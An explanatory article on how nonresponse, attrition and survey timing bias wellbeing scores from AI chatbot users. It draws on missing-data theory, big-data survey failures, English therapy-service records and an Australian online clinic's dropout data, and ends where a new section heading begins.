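# Nonresponse, attrition and survey timing as sources of bias in wellbeing feedback from AI users

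## How missing answers distort a wellbeing score

Wellbeing feedback is what users of an AI system report about their own mood, symptoms or satisfaction. Companies and researchers collect it to find out whether a chatbot, companion app or online therapy program helps people, and they usually reduce it to an average. The average covers only the users who answered, so if the others feel worse, it overstates users' wellbeing. This error is called nonresponse bias. Most of the theory about it comes from pollsters and medical researchers, who have worked on the problem for decades.

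Wellbeing feedback ranges from a single click to a clinical questionnaire. The simplest form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 300 people who donated their ChatGPT data, describes exports that list the replies each user had rated. Companion and therapy apps add mood check-ins, and some use standard symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Surveys fall between clicks and clinical questionnaires. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues put eleven multiple-choice questions in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and collected 4,076 responses. They also measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and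 problematic use in a parallel 28-day trial with 981 participants. The team warned of selection bias in the pop-up survey because answering it was optional.

### How an answer goes missing

Nonresponse, in the narrow sense, means that a user sees a question and does not answer it. Attrition means that users stop using the product or leave the study, so that later questions never reach them or go unanswered. Prompt timing is the rule that decides when a rating request or questionnaire appears. It takes effect before nonresponse or attrition because it determines who sees the question and in what mood. Where the question appears can also matter. Phang and colleagues studied a voice feature that had first launched on phones, but their pop-up ran only on the web, so anyone who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone could not answer.

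How missing answers affect the average depends on the response probability, which is the overall chance that a given user answers a given question. It is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose half of the users who are getting worse have already left an app, half of those who remain see the check-in, and a fifth of those who see it answer. The response probability in that group is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. A team that looked only at the last step would think it was hearing from 20% of the group.

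The standard terms for why answers are missing go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the missing data.

Answers are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when their absence has nothing to do with the user or the answer. For example, a server fault might delete one in ten mood check-ins at random. The remaining check-ins are still a fair sample of all those sent, so the missing answers only make the score less precise.

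Answers are *missing at random* (MAR) when, among users who are alike on what the app has recorded, the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been. The name can mislead, since missingness may be far from random across all users. For example, phone users might skip the check-in more often than laptop users and also feel worse on average, which would make the raw average too high. But if unhappy and happy users of the same device are equally likely to answer, the analyst can recover the right figure by averaging each device group separately and weighting each average by that group's share of all users.

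Answers are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when whether users respond depends on what their answer would have been, even among users with the same recorded data. Suppose two users have identical records before tonight's check-in, including the same phone, the same history with the chatbot and the same score last week. One feels hopeless and swipes the check-in away because of it, while the other feels fine and answers.

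*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook treatment of Rubin's scheme, describes MCAR (missing completely at random) as often unrealistic and notes that most simple fixes work only under it. The simplest is the complete-case average, the mean over those who answered, which is also what a product dashboard normally shows.

### A thousand users and 210 answers

Take an app with 1,000 users and one question: how are you feeling, from 0 to 10?

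| Group | Users | Score they would give | Share who answer | Answers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 400 | 8 | 30% | 120 |
| Steady | 400 | 6 | 20% | 80 |
| Deteriorating | 200 | 3 | 5% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.2 on average | 21% | 210 |

The true mean is 6.2, but the 210 respondents average 7.0. Deteriorating users make up 20% of the user base but only about 5% of respondents.

A short derivation shows where the extra 0.8 comes from. Write p for a user's response probability and y for the score that user would give. On average, the answers that arrive add up to the sum of p × y over all users, and their number is the sum of p. So:

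respondent mean = average(p × y) / average(p)

Subtract the true mean, average(y), and put everything over the same denominator:

respondent mean − true mean = [average(p × y) − average(p) × average(y)] / average(p)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of response probability p and score y, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The error in the score is therefore this covariance divided by the average response probability. In the example, average(p × y) is 0.4 × 0.30 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.20 × 6 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.47, and average(p) × average(y) is 0.21 × 6.2 = 1.302. The covariance is 1.47 − 1.302 = 0.168, so the error is 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.8.

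On this account, a low response rate does not distort the score by itself. If all three groups answered at 21%, the answers would come from 84 thriving, 84 steady and 42 deteriorating users and would average 6.2. Halving every group's original rate, to 15%, 10% and 2.5%, would leave the respondents' average at 7.0, because the covariance and the denominator would both halve. Raising every rate by ten percentage points would reduce the error to about 0.54, because the covariance would stay at 0.168 while the denominator grew to 0.31. If unhappy users are more likely to answer, perhaps to complain, the covariance is negative and the score is too low.

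Whether the example is MAR or MNAR depends partly on the app's records. If the records already identified each person's group, the missing answers would be MAR, and an analyst could weight each thriving respondent by 1/0.30, each steady one by 1/0.20 and each deteriorating one by 1/0.05. These weights restore the original group sizes of 400, 400 and 200 and the mean of 6.2. If the records contain nothing that distinguishes the groups, the same nonresponse is MNAR and the analyst cannot calculate these weights.

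### Why a huge sample does not help

Popular AI products have hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny response rate yields an enormous pile of answers. It is tempting to think that the pile makes up for the gaps. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out why it does not. Meng replaces each response probability with a plain record of who answered (1) and who did not (0), which makes the covariance identity exact for any dataset. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0/1 record is √(f(1−f)), where f is the share of the population that answered. Dividing by f gives:

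error = correlation × √((1−f)/f) × standard deviation of the scores

In the example, the correlation is about 0.225, the middle factor is √(0.79/0.21), or 1.94, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.83. Their product is again 0.8.

The number of answers enters the formula only through f. Ten thousand answers from a million users and a million answers from a hundred million users both give an f of 1%, so with the same correlation they have the same error. At that response rate, the middle factor is close to 10, and a correlation of 0.05 produces an error of half a standard deviation, which is about the typical error when estimating the average from four randomly chosen users.

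A correlation of 0.05 can indicate strong selection when few people respond, because a low response rate limits how large the correlation can get. Meng calculates that if the population splits evenly on a yes/no question and 1% of it answers, the correlation cannot exceed roughly 0.1, which it reaches only if every respondent is on the same side. A correlation of 0.05 is about half that maximum. It corresponds to a sample that is 75% "yes" drawn from a population that is 50% "yes", with one side answering three times as often as the other. This selection is milder than in the 1,000-user example, where thriving users answer six times as often as deteriorating ones.

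Even much weaker selection makes a large sample far less accurate. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and being in the sample. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are roughly as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

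As more answers come in, the usual margin of error shrinks, so confidence in the wrong number grows. In the example, where the true score is 6.2, 210 answers give a textbook 95% interval of about 6.8 to 7.2. With a thousand times as many users behaving the same way, the interval narrows to 6.99 to 7.01. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. The pattern also appeared in a 2024 election poll. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that the poll's estimates of Trump's vote fell within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

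The best-known demonstration is *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official count of first COVID-19 doses. A survey that recruited through Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 every two weeks, and an Ipsos panel for the news site Axios about 1,000 a week. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The Ipsos panel was off by about 4 points in mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

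Very slight selection can cause this. When roughly one adult in a thousand answers, a correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and being in the sample is enough to move the estimate by 17 points.

Weighting did not correct the estimates. The Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race, among other things, and still overstated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither big survey used in its weights, contributed to the error. They attribute the small panel's accuracy to careful recruitment, which included giving tablets to people without internet access. But two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked missed the official figure, so small size does not guarantee accuracy.

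Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept the overestimate in *Big data, big problems*. They object, however, that a correlation calculated from the total error also includes the effect of misreporting, such as people wrongly saying they have had the vaccine. They also say that they built the survey to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either purpose. By early May 2021, its ranking of states agreed well with the official one (rank correlation 0.8). They are right that a biased survey can be useful for some purposes, but it is harder to accept that this bias was steady, since the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The survey therefore exaggerated both the level and how fast it changed.

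A product team that tracks its users' average mood score from month to month relies on the same steadiness. If the ten deteriorating respondents in the example stopped answering, the score would rise from 7.0 to 7.2 without anyone feeling different. A change caused by different people answering is called a composition effect.

### The same answers fit different truths

Bradley and colleagues could measure the error because the CDC had counted the doses, but no agency keeps a comparable record of how chatbot users feel. A team that has only the answers cannot tell from them whether the users who didn't answer feel differently from those who did. Here are two accounts of the 790 users in the example who did not answer.

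| Score | Answers received | Silent users, if the chance of answering depends on mood | Silent users, if everyone answers at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 280 | 451 |
| 6 | 80 | 320 | 301 |
| 3 | 10 | 190 | 38 |
| Mean of all 1,000 users | | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The same responses fit two explanations. If answers are missing not at random (MNAR), the true mean is 6.2. If they are missing completely at random (MCAR), the complete-case average is correct and far fewer of the app's users are in trouble than in the first case. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same mix of eights, sixes and threes.

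In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) write the share of all users who feel a certain way as the share who answered with that score, divided by the response probability at that score. In the data, 12%, 8% and 1% of all users answered with 8, 6 and 3 respectively. The response probabilities are unknown, except that the resulting shares must add up to 100%. Probabilities of 30%, 20% and 5% meet this requirement, giving shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. So does a probability of 21% at every score, which gives shares of about 57%, 38% and 5%. Chen and colleagues therefore compute bounds, the lowest and highest true averages compatible with the data, and give a single figure only under further assumptions.

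Better records do not remove the difficulty. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version that covers any amount of recorded history. Any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data has one part that describes the recorded answers and the pattern of gaps, and another that describes the missing answers given the recorded ones. Its MAR counterpart keeps the first part but replaces the second with the assumption that people who left a gap resemble other people with the same recorded history. The two models fit the data equally well, because only the part they share can be checked against the data, but they can give completely different estimates of the missing answers. Tests of MAR against MNAR do exist, but they assume a particular family of MNAR models, and the data cannot be used to confirm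 that assumption.

Researchers nevertheless often write as though their data had shown whether answers were missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Lalk, Väth and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Online-Based Self-Help Program for Patients With Panic Disorder*, randomized 156 German-speaking patients to a 12-week online course or usual care. At the end, 25 patients had not completed the main panic questionnaire and 29 had not completed the wellbeing index. The team checked whether characteristics recorded at the start predicted who dropped out. Women and patients on medication were somewhat more likely to complete the panic questionnaire, but starting scores on the outcomes made no detectable difference. The team concluded from this that the data supported MAR over MNAR, and it filled in the missing scores with a method that assumes MAR.

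The conclusion does not follow, because MNAR is a claim about the scores nobody saw, which here are the missing week 12 scores. Suppose two patients start with the same panic score. One improves and fills in the final questionnaire, while the other gets worse, becomes discouraged and leaves. Their starting scores can't predict which of them drops out, even though dropout depends entirely on how they fare. The check could have provided evidence against MCAR if starting scores had predicted dropout, but it was a weak check even for that, with fewer than thirty patients missing. The team had also measured everyone it could at week 6. It could have used those scores to learn more about who was getting worse before they left, though not how they ended up.

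Three patients in the trial's control group reported suicidal thoughts, so the researchers rightly stopped their questionnaires and contacted them. Their remaining answers were therefore missing because of their condition. An analysis that used those reports could have allowed for this, but the researchers filled in missing scores using age, gender and starting scores. Lalk and colleagues also reran their main outcomes under several other assumptions, including one in which patients who left the course fared like the control group. These reruns are more useful than the dropout check because they show how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

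### Who answers questions about AI assistants

If the answers cannot show whether nonresponse is selective, the next best option is to compare people who answer with people who answer less, using information researchers have about both groups. A few studies of AI users allow this comparison.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. They compared 129 people who finished the questionnaire with 108 who finished only part of it, and reported that 81.4% of the completers used AI chat daily, against 28.7% of the partial responders. The counts suggest that most of this gap comes from how missing answers were treated. The two percentages correspond to 105 and 31 people, and the total of 136 matches the number of daily users among the 171 respondents who gave complete background data.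 If those 171 include all the completers, only 42 partial responders stated how often they used AI, and 31 of them (74%) used it daily. The 28.7% seems to count people who left the question blank as people who do not use AI every day. Completers are probably somewhat heavier users, but by a much smaller margin than the reported percentages imply.

Completers rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT at 3.83 out of 5 and partial responders at 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.301). The difference is in the same direction as in the 1,000-user example, but only 20 partial responders had rated ChatGPT. The comparison could therefore easily have missed a real gap of a third of a point, and Awan and colleagues caution that it has little statistical power.

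Users with lower wellbeing are sometimes more likely to share their data. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) reports on a survey of people who use Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Participants could also upload their chat logs, and 237 did. These donors had lower wellbeing than the other participants. They were also more often single, had used the service for longer and confided more in chatbots. A request to share intimate conversations may appeal most to people who value those conversations highly. The researchers adjusted for the difference with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating alongside the outcome under study. Their equation for donating included length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but not wellbeing.

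A study's eligibility rules can also favor people who have used an AI for longer. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This is reasonable for a study of how use evolves, but it excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT for a few weeks and gave up.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 weekly ChatGPT users for their records from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. All 767 had donated their chat histories months earlier. The 425 who agreed to share their Prolific records had similar daily ChatGPT use to those who declined. This is mildly reassuring about amount of use, but the comparison did not cover mood. It also left out people who refuse every intrusive request, since everyone in it had already agreed to one. In a separate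 survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by the same team, newcomers with fewer than 100 approved submissions made up a smaller share of the sample than of the platform's active pool, so experienced survey-takers were more likely to answer.

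## Two English therapy services that measured the same patients in two ways

Researchers seldom have a recent score for someone whose final questionnaire is missing, so they usually cannot tell whether people stop answering because they are getting worse. Two English therapy services happened to collect such scores. They opened in 2006 in Doncaster, in Yorkshire, and Newham, in inner London, as government-funded pilots for a national expansion of therapy for depression and anxiety. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated their first thirteen months.

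Doncaster's staff mostly guided patients through self-help workbooks by phone. Newham's mostly gave face-to-face cognitive behavioral therapy. Both services asked patients to complete the PHQ-9 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety) at every session. They less often used a questionnaire about employment and the CORE-OM, which covers psychological distress more broadly. The table covers patients who had attended at least twice and had since left the service.

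| Measure | When staff gave it | Doncaster: patients with a score after treatment | Newham: patients with a score after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| CORE-OM | Assessment, every sixth session, end of treatment | 6% | 56% |
| Employment form | Assessment, every sixth session, end of treatment | 27% | 54% |

Session-by-session measurement works because staff don't need to know in advance which session will be the last. If a patient comes four times and never returns, the score from the fourth visit becomes the final score. A form saved for the end of treatment never reaches that patient. The gaps in the occasional forms therefore came largely from attrition and prompt timing, not only from patients refusing to answer. Doncaster's patients averaged 4.9 sessions, so many left before a sixth. But attrition can hardly explain a completion rate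 of 6%, and staff there probably skipped the CORE-OM with many patients who finished as planned.

### What the other scores showed

When a patient's CORE-OM or employment form was missing, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 usually showed how that patient had fared, so no statistical model was needed to estimate the outcome. These scores served as a benchmark, as the official count of vaccine doses did for the COVID-19 surveys, but had the advantage of covering individual patients.

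At each site, Clark and colleagues compared improvement on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 between patients who had CORE-OM scores from both before and after treatment and those who did not. They repeated this for patients with and without complete data on the employment form. In seven of the eight comparisons (two sites, two forms and two outcomes), the patients with complete data had improved significantly more (p < .001).

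The exception was depression in Doncaster when the researchers split patients by whether they had complete CORE-OM scores. Only 92 patients there did, so the comparison was imprecise. If staff often skipped the form for reasons unrelated to the patient, one could also infer less about a patient from a missing form.

To measure the gap, the team calculated each group's effect size, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Effect sizes were on average 1.72 times as large among patients with complete data, and the ratio ranged from 1.09 to 2.47.

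The size of the error depends on how many patients have incomplete data. At a ratio of 1.72, patients with complete data improve by 1.72 units for every 1 unit among the others. If 56% of patients have complete data, as with the CORE-OM in Newham, the true average improvement is 0.56 × 1.72 + 0.44 × 1, or about 1.40. A service that used only complete cases would report 1.72, which is 23% too high. If only 27% had complete data, as with Doncaster's employment form, the overstatement would be 44%. An error of that size could easily make an average service look very good, though these figures are rough because the ratio varied so much between comparisons.

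The result rules out MCAR (missing completely at random) for the occasional forms, but it does not establish MNAR (missing not at random), because an analyst who also has the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores might use them to explain why forms are missing.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the patients with missing forms improved less because they had less therapy, partly through dropping out. At both sites these patients did have significantly fewer sessions, but this also meant less time between their first and last scores. Patients answered the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at the start of a session or just before it, and sessions were typically about two weeks apart. The "final" score of someone who came twice therefore reflects an assessment interview and perhaps two weeks of ordinary life. Depression and anxiety often ease without therapy, especially when they began recently, so patients who stayed for months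 had longer to improve on their own. The published comparison does not hold the number of sessions constant. It shows that patients with missing forms had improved less when staff last saw them, which is enough to bias a service's results, but the difference might have been smaller if everyone had answered on the same date.

### Patients and months outside the record

The 99.6% in Doncaster is a share of only the patients who came at least twice. Over the thirteen months, 3,102 people whom the service considered potentially suitable finished their involvement with it. Of these, 877 never attended and 571 came once, so the 1,648 patients with before-and-after scores were 53% of the total. In Newham, 87 of 369 such people never attended and 33 came once.

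No questionnaire schedule can measure change in people who attend only one session, and their outcomes are hard to guess. In Doncaster, 44% of these people agreed with the service that they needed no further treatment from it, and another 22% declined more treatment. The remaining 34%, nearly 200 people, did not get in touch again, and staff could not reach them.

Doncaster's scores are also open to doubt because clinicians read most of the questions out over the phone and typed in the answers, so patients were reporting their progress to the person treating them. Faija, Bee and colleagues (2022), in *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools*, examined 16 recordings of phone sessions from the later national program and found that clinicians often shortened or reworded the questions. One reduced an item about feeling like a failure or having let one's family down to "feeling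 bad about yourself". When patients gave answers that were not on the scale, such as "definitely" or "half the time", clinicians usually did not ask which option they meant. Faija and colleagues also cite earlier research in which decision-makers worried that patients questioned on the spot might feel pressure to report improvement.

If all patients exaggerated equally, the comparison between complete and incomplete cases would still be valid. It would be biased if patients who stayed longer grew fonder of their clinician and more eager to report good news. But this cannot fully explain the gap between the two groups, because the same gap appeared in Newham, where patients mostly filled in paper forms before their sessions.

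A last-session score also doesn't show how patients do after treatment ends. In early 2008 the Doncaster service randomly selected 893 of the 1,444 former patients who had finished treatment at least four months earlier. It mailed them the questionnaires and phoned those who did not reply, a more limited follow-up than some hospital surveys use. In total, 452 people (51%) answered. Clark and colleagues report that respondents had been significantly less depressed at their last session than the full sample, which would again make the results look too good.

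The printed averages are weak evidence of selective nonresponse at follow-up. Respondents had a mean final PHQ-9 score of 7.4, against 7.5 for all 1,648 treated patients. With 452 respondents, the difference would have to be about two-thirds of a point to produce the reported test result, though the "full sample" may have been a different group. In Newham, where 60 of 165 former patients replied, Clark and colleagues found no difference in earlier scores.

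Some of the patients who answered the follow-up had relapsed, and how the others were doing is unknown. An average of 42 weeks after treatment, the recovery rate had fallen from 56% to 50% among Doncaster's respondents and from 57% to 42% among Newham's.

### Do people leave therapy because they are worse or better?

Several other studies support Clark and colleagues' finding that patients who leave early tend to do badly. In *Early changes, attrition, and dose–response in low intensity psychological interventions*, Delgadillo, McMillan and colleagues (2014) analyzed the records of 1,850 patients in brief guided self-help and educational programs and found that dropout was associated with poor outcomes. How people miss appointments also seems to matter. Among 5,253 clients of 83 therapists, Xiao (2017) found smaller and slower improvement in those who missed appointments without canceling,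 particularly before the third session, but not in those who canceled.

Satisfaction can fall shortly before someone leaves. Hauber, Boon and Vermeiren (2020), in *Therapeutic Relationship and Dropout in High-Risk Adolescents' Intensive Group Psychotherapeutic Programme*, followed 105 young people in The Hague who rated their relationship with the therapists and the group after each weekly session, on a scale from 0 to 40. Those who later dropped out began with an average of 26.5, close to the 27.3 of those who completed the program. By their last sessions, the averages were 23.8 for dropouts and 32.3 for completers. A check on starting scores, like the one in the panic disorder trial by Lalk and colleagues, would not have distinguished the two groups. Recent ratings were more useful but would still have missed most dropouts. Within the last three sessions, ratings fell sharply for 14 of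 the 36 dropouts and 5 of the 69 completers.

The longest follow-up, and one of the smallest, is Okamoto, Miyake and colleagues' *A 10-year follow-up study of completers versus dropouts* (2017), which traced women in Japan who had joined a ten-session therapy group for eating disorders. Ten years later, 30 of the 36 traced completers were doing well, compared with none of the 10 dropouts. Another seven dropouts could not be included because they had also left the outpatient clinic. The study cannot separate the effect of leaving from the effect of whatever made these women leave, but either way, a researcher who heard only from completers would greatly overestimate how well the whole group was doing.

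A rival explanation is that many people leave therapy because they have improved enough. In the "good-enough level" model, patients and therapists monitor progress and stop once the improvement is sufficient for the patient's purposes. Patients who improve quickly therefore have shorter treatments than those who improve slowly, so the number of sessions is more a result of progress than its cause. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, found this pattern in British primary care. Among 1,472 clients who began with scores in the clinical range, 88% of those who attended one session recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve.

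Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature*, pooled the available studies and found no overall association between length of treatment and outcome. The estimated correlation was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to 0.36. That range includes both a strong tendency for shorter treatments to end better and a moderate tendency for them to end worse. They found clearer support for another prediction of the GEL model, that people in longer treatments start with worse symptoms and improve more slowly.

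Barkham and colleagues included only clients who had a planned ending and completed the CORE-OM at both the beginning and the end, so their 88% does not contradict the studies of dropout. Someone who gave up in despair after one session and never came back could not lower the figure. Several of the other studies in the review also selected planned endings. The good-enough level may well describe people who agree with their therapist to stop, but we cannot tell from these studies whether it describes people who drop out.

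Much therefore depends on what counts as dropping out. In *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting*, Hanevik, Røvik and colleagues (2023) studied a Norwegian program modeled on the English one. They found that 133 of 526 clients (25.3%) left before completing six sessions, not counting those who had met their goals early and agreed with the therapist to stop. The reasons for leaving were still often unclear. Therapists could not contact 36% of the dropouts, and gave an unsatisfactory effect as the reason for only 4.5%. Earlier research that Hanevik and colleagues review links dropout to both severe and mild symptoms, perhaps because some people find therapy unmanageable while others feel they don't need it.

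Patients who leave early are probably a mixed group, and many of them have made some progress. In *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, patients who ended treatment early had improved on average, though by much less than those who ended as planned. A final form samples this group unevenly, because patients who recover quickly and agree to stop can fill it in at their last appointment, while those who stop coming without notice cannot. The missing patients in Doncaster and Newham could therefore do worse on average even if the good-enough level correctly describes many short treatments.

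Someone who stops using a chatbot or companion app may have found friends or may have given up on feeling better. The usage log looks the same either way, and these apps have no agreed ending to help tell the two groups apart. The groups can also cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 users leave, half with a PHQ-9 score of 3 and half with 17, while those who stay average 10. The leavers also average 10, so the complete-case average is correct, even though the remaining data exclude 50 people with moderately severe depression.

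### What the national program measures now

The pilots' high completion rates led the national program to adopt session-by-session measurement. The program, now called NHS Talking Therapies, still measures patients this way, according to NHS England's *Service standards*. Faija and colleagues cite a completeness rate of 98% for scores before and after treatment. Completion still differs between measures, however. According to a guide by OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS records, very few patients complete the program's separate patient experience questionnaire. The NHS therefore knows how symptoms changed for nearly everyone it treats, but far less about what patients thought of their care.

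The meaning of "treats" has not changed much either. Wells explains in *Exploring the relationship between psychotropic medication usage and Talking Therapies treatment outcomes* that a completed course requires at least two sessions, and NHS Digital (2026), which publishes the program's statistics, still measures improvement from the first score to the last. In June 2026, NHS Digital counted 160,175 referrals that ended for any reason. Of these, 58,029 had finished a course, and 68.5% of that group showed reliable improvement, meaning a change too large to attribute to measurement error. The improvement rate excludes the other 102,000 or so referrals, which are not all treatment failures because they include people who never started.

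PoliticsHome, a political news site, reported a related complaint from therapists that NHS England's data gave a misleading picture of waiting lists and recovery because it included hundreds of thousands of people who had dropped out without any follow-up. The two-session rule makes the complaint partly right about the recovery rate. Someone who quits after one session is left out, but someone who quits after two is counted with the score they gave at the second, so the service cannot improve its rate by losing track of that person.

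## An online therapy course with a third of its final scores missing

When a patient leaves an NHS talking therapy, the service usually has a score from the last session. Online courses tend to ask less often, so the latest score from a patient who stops logging in may be weeks old. MindSpot, a national online mental health clinic in Australia, asks patients for symptom scores before treatment, in week 4, at the end of treatment in week 8, and in week 20. *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,701 people who started the clinic's Wellbeing Course, five lessons of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression and anxiety. The clinic sent weekly reminders by email and phone, but 2,430 patients (36%) gave no score at week 8.

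The number of lessons a patient had completed predicted whether their final score was missing far better than any other recorded variable. By the study's measure, it explained 60.3% of the variation in who was missing, and adding age and starting symptoms raised this only to 60.8%.

| Lessons completed | Patients | No final score | Improvement on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,102 | 10% | 49% |
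| 4 | 653 | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 718 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 715 | 92% | 33% |
| 1 | 513 | 95% | 29% |

The improvement figures depend on the patients who answered. In the bottom row, about 26 people did, and the 95% interval runs from 13% to 45%. The pattern for anxiety is less regular, since patients who completed one lesson improved by 40% and those who completed three by 35%.

The lessons may not have caused the difference in improvement, since people who feel better may be more willing to carry on. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2026) say in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* that it is unclear whether people need to use an app more to benefit more. This uncertainty matters little for estimating missing scores, because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it.

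### Simple ways to fill the gap

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, describes three options for handling missing final scores: researchers can leave out people without one, fill in the missing scores, or fit a model to the scores people did give.

Leaving out patients without a final score gives the complete-case average, which at MindSpot was a PHQ-9 score of 6.3. This would be a fair estimate for all patients if the final scores were missing completely at random (MCAR), but that is very hard to believe given the table.

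The simplest way to fill in a missing final score is to copy an earlier one. Carrying the first score forward assumes that the missing patients did not change, and gives them an average of 13.1. Carrying their last available score forward gives 10.4. The missing patients had therefore already improved by an average of 2.7 points when the clinic last heard from them.

These methods can be too optimistic about a patient who gets worse after leaving, although many researchers regard them as cautious because they give no credit for unrecorded improvement. They also treat each estimated score as if it had been measured. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients*, a study of people treated with spinal cord stimulation, notes that filling each gap with a single value ignores the uncertainty about that value, so the margin of error is too small.

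### Models that use the rest of the record

A mixed model describes each patient's scores as a line with its own starting point and slope, and assumes that these lines vary around an average line. It uses every available score, including those from a patient who answered only at the start and in week 4. The model estimates that patient's week 8 score by extending their line, but adjusts the line toward the average because two scores are weak evidence about one person. The analyst can also let the average line differ by lessons completed. The model then adjusts the line of a patient who stopped after one lesson toward the average for others who stopped there, rather than the average for patients who finished the course.

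Multiple imputation fills each gap several times:

1. The analyst uses the patients who have final scores to predict a final score from recorded information, such as starting symptoms and lessons completed.
2. For each missing patient, a computer draws a score at random from the range that the prediction allows. It repeats this to produce, say, 20 complete datasets.
3. The analyst calculates the average in each dataset and takes the mean of the 20 results.
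4. The margin of error combines the ordinary sampling error with the disagreement between datasets. For M datasets, the total variance is the average variance within them plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance between them.

Karin and colleagues tried both techniques alongside their main one, generalized estimating equations, which models the average change in a group without fitting a line for each person. When the model included lessons completed and starting symptoms, the main technique estimated an average score of 8.8 for the missing patients. Multiple imputation also estimated 8.8, with a wider 95% interval (8.4 to 9.2, against 8.6 to 8.9).

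Final scores were available for 63.7% of patients, so the average for all patients is 0.637 × 6.3 plus 0.363 times the score assigned to the rest. The last column below compares this average with a starting average of about 12.1, calculated from the study's estimate that scores fell by 48% to 6.3.

| Treatment of the missing scores | Average for missing patients | Average for all 6,701 | Overall improvement |
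|---|---|---|---|
| Same as patients who answered | 6.3 | 6.3 | 48% |
| Adjusted for lessons completed and starting symptoms | 8.8 | 7.2 | 40% |
| Last score carried forward | 10.4 | 7.8 | 36% |
| First score carried forward | 13.1 | 8.8 | 27% |

The course looks helpful in every row, but there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the most generous assumption gives nearly twice as much improvement as the harshest.

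### Weighting the patients who answered

Inverse probability weighting, which recovered the true mean in the 1,000-user example, weights each respondent by one divided by the probability that people with the same record respond, and leaves missing scores blank. Karin and colleagues did not use it, but their figures are detailed enough to illustrate it.

A patient who completed all five lessons had a 90% chance of answering and gets a weight of 1.1. The weights for four, three, two and one lessons are about 2, 4.5, 12.5 and 20. Of the 513 patients who completed one lesson, about 26 answered, and their answers represent the whole group. Applying the weights to the improvement figures above lowers the average improvement from 48% to 44%.

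The same figures give a rough check on the models. If missing patients improved as much as respondents who had completed the same number of lessons, their average score would have fallen by about 37%, from 13.1 to about 8.3. Karin and colleagues' model that adjusts only for lessons completed gives 8.1.

Large weights make the result depend on very few people. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, recommends limiting weights to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. At MindSpot this would reduce the weight of a one-lesson patient from 20 to 12.5. The estimate would be steadier, but one-lesson patients, whom the data represent worst, would lose more than a third of their influence on it.

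### Why engagement mattered and age did not

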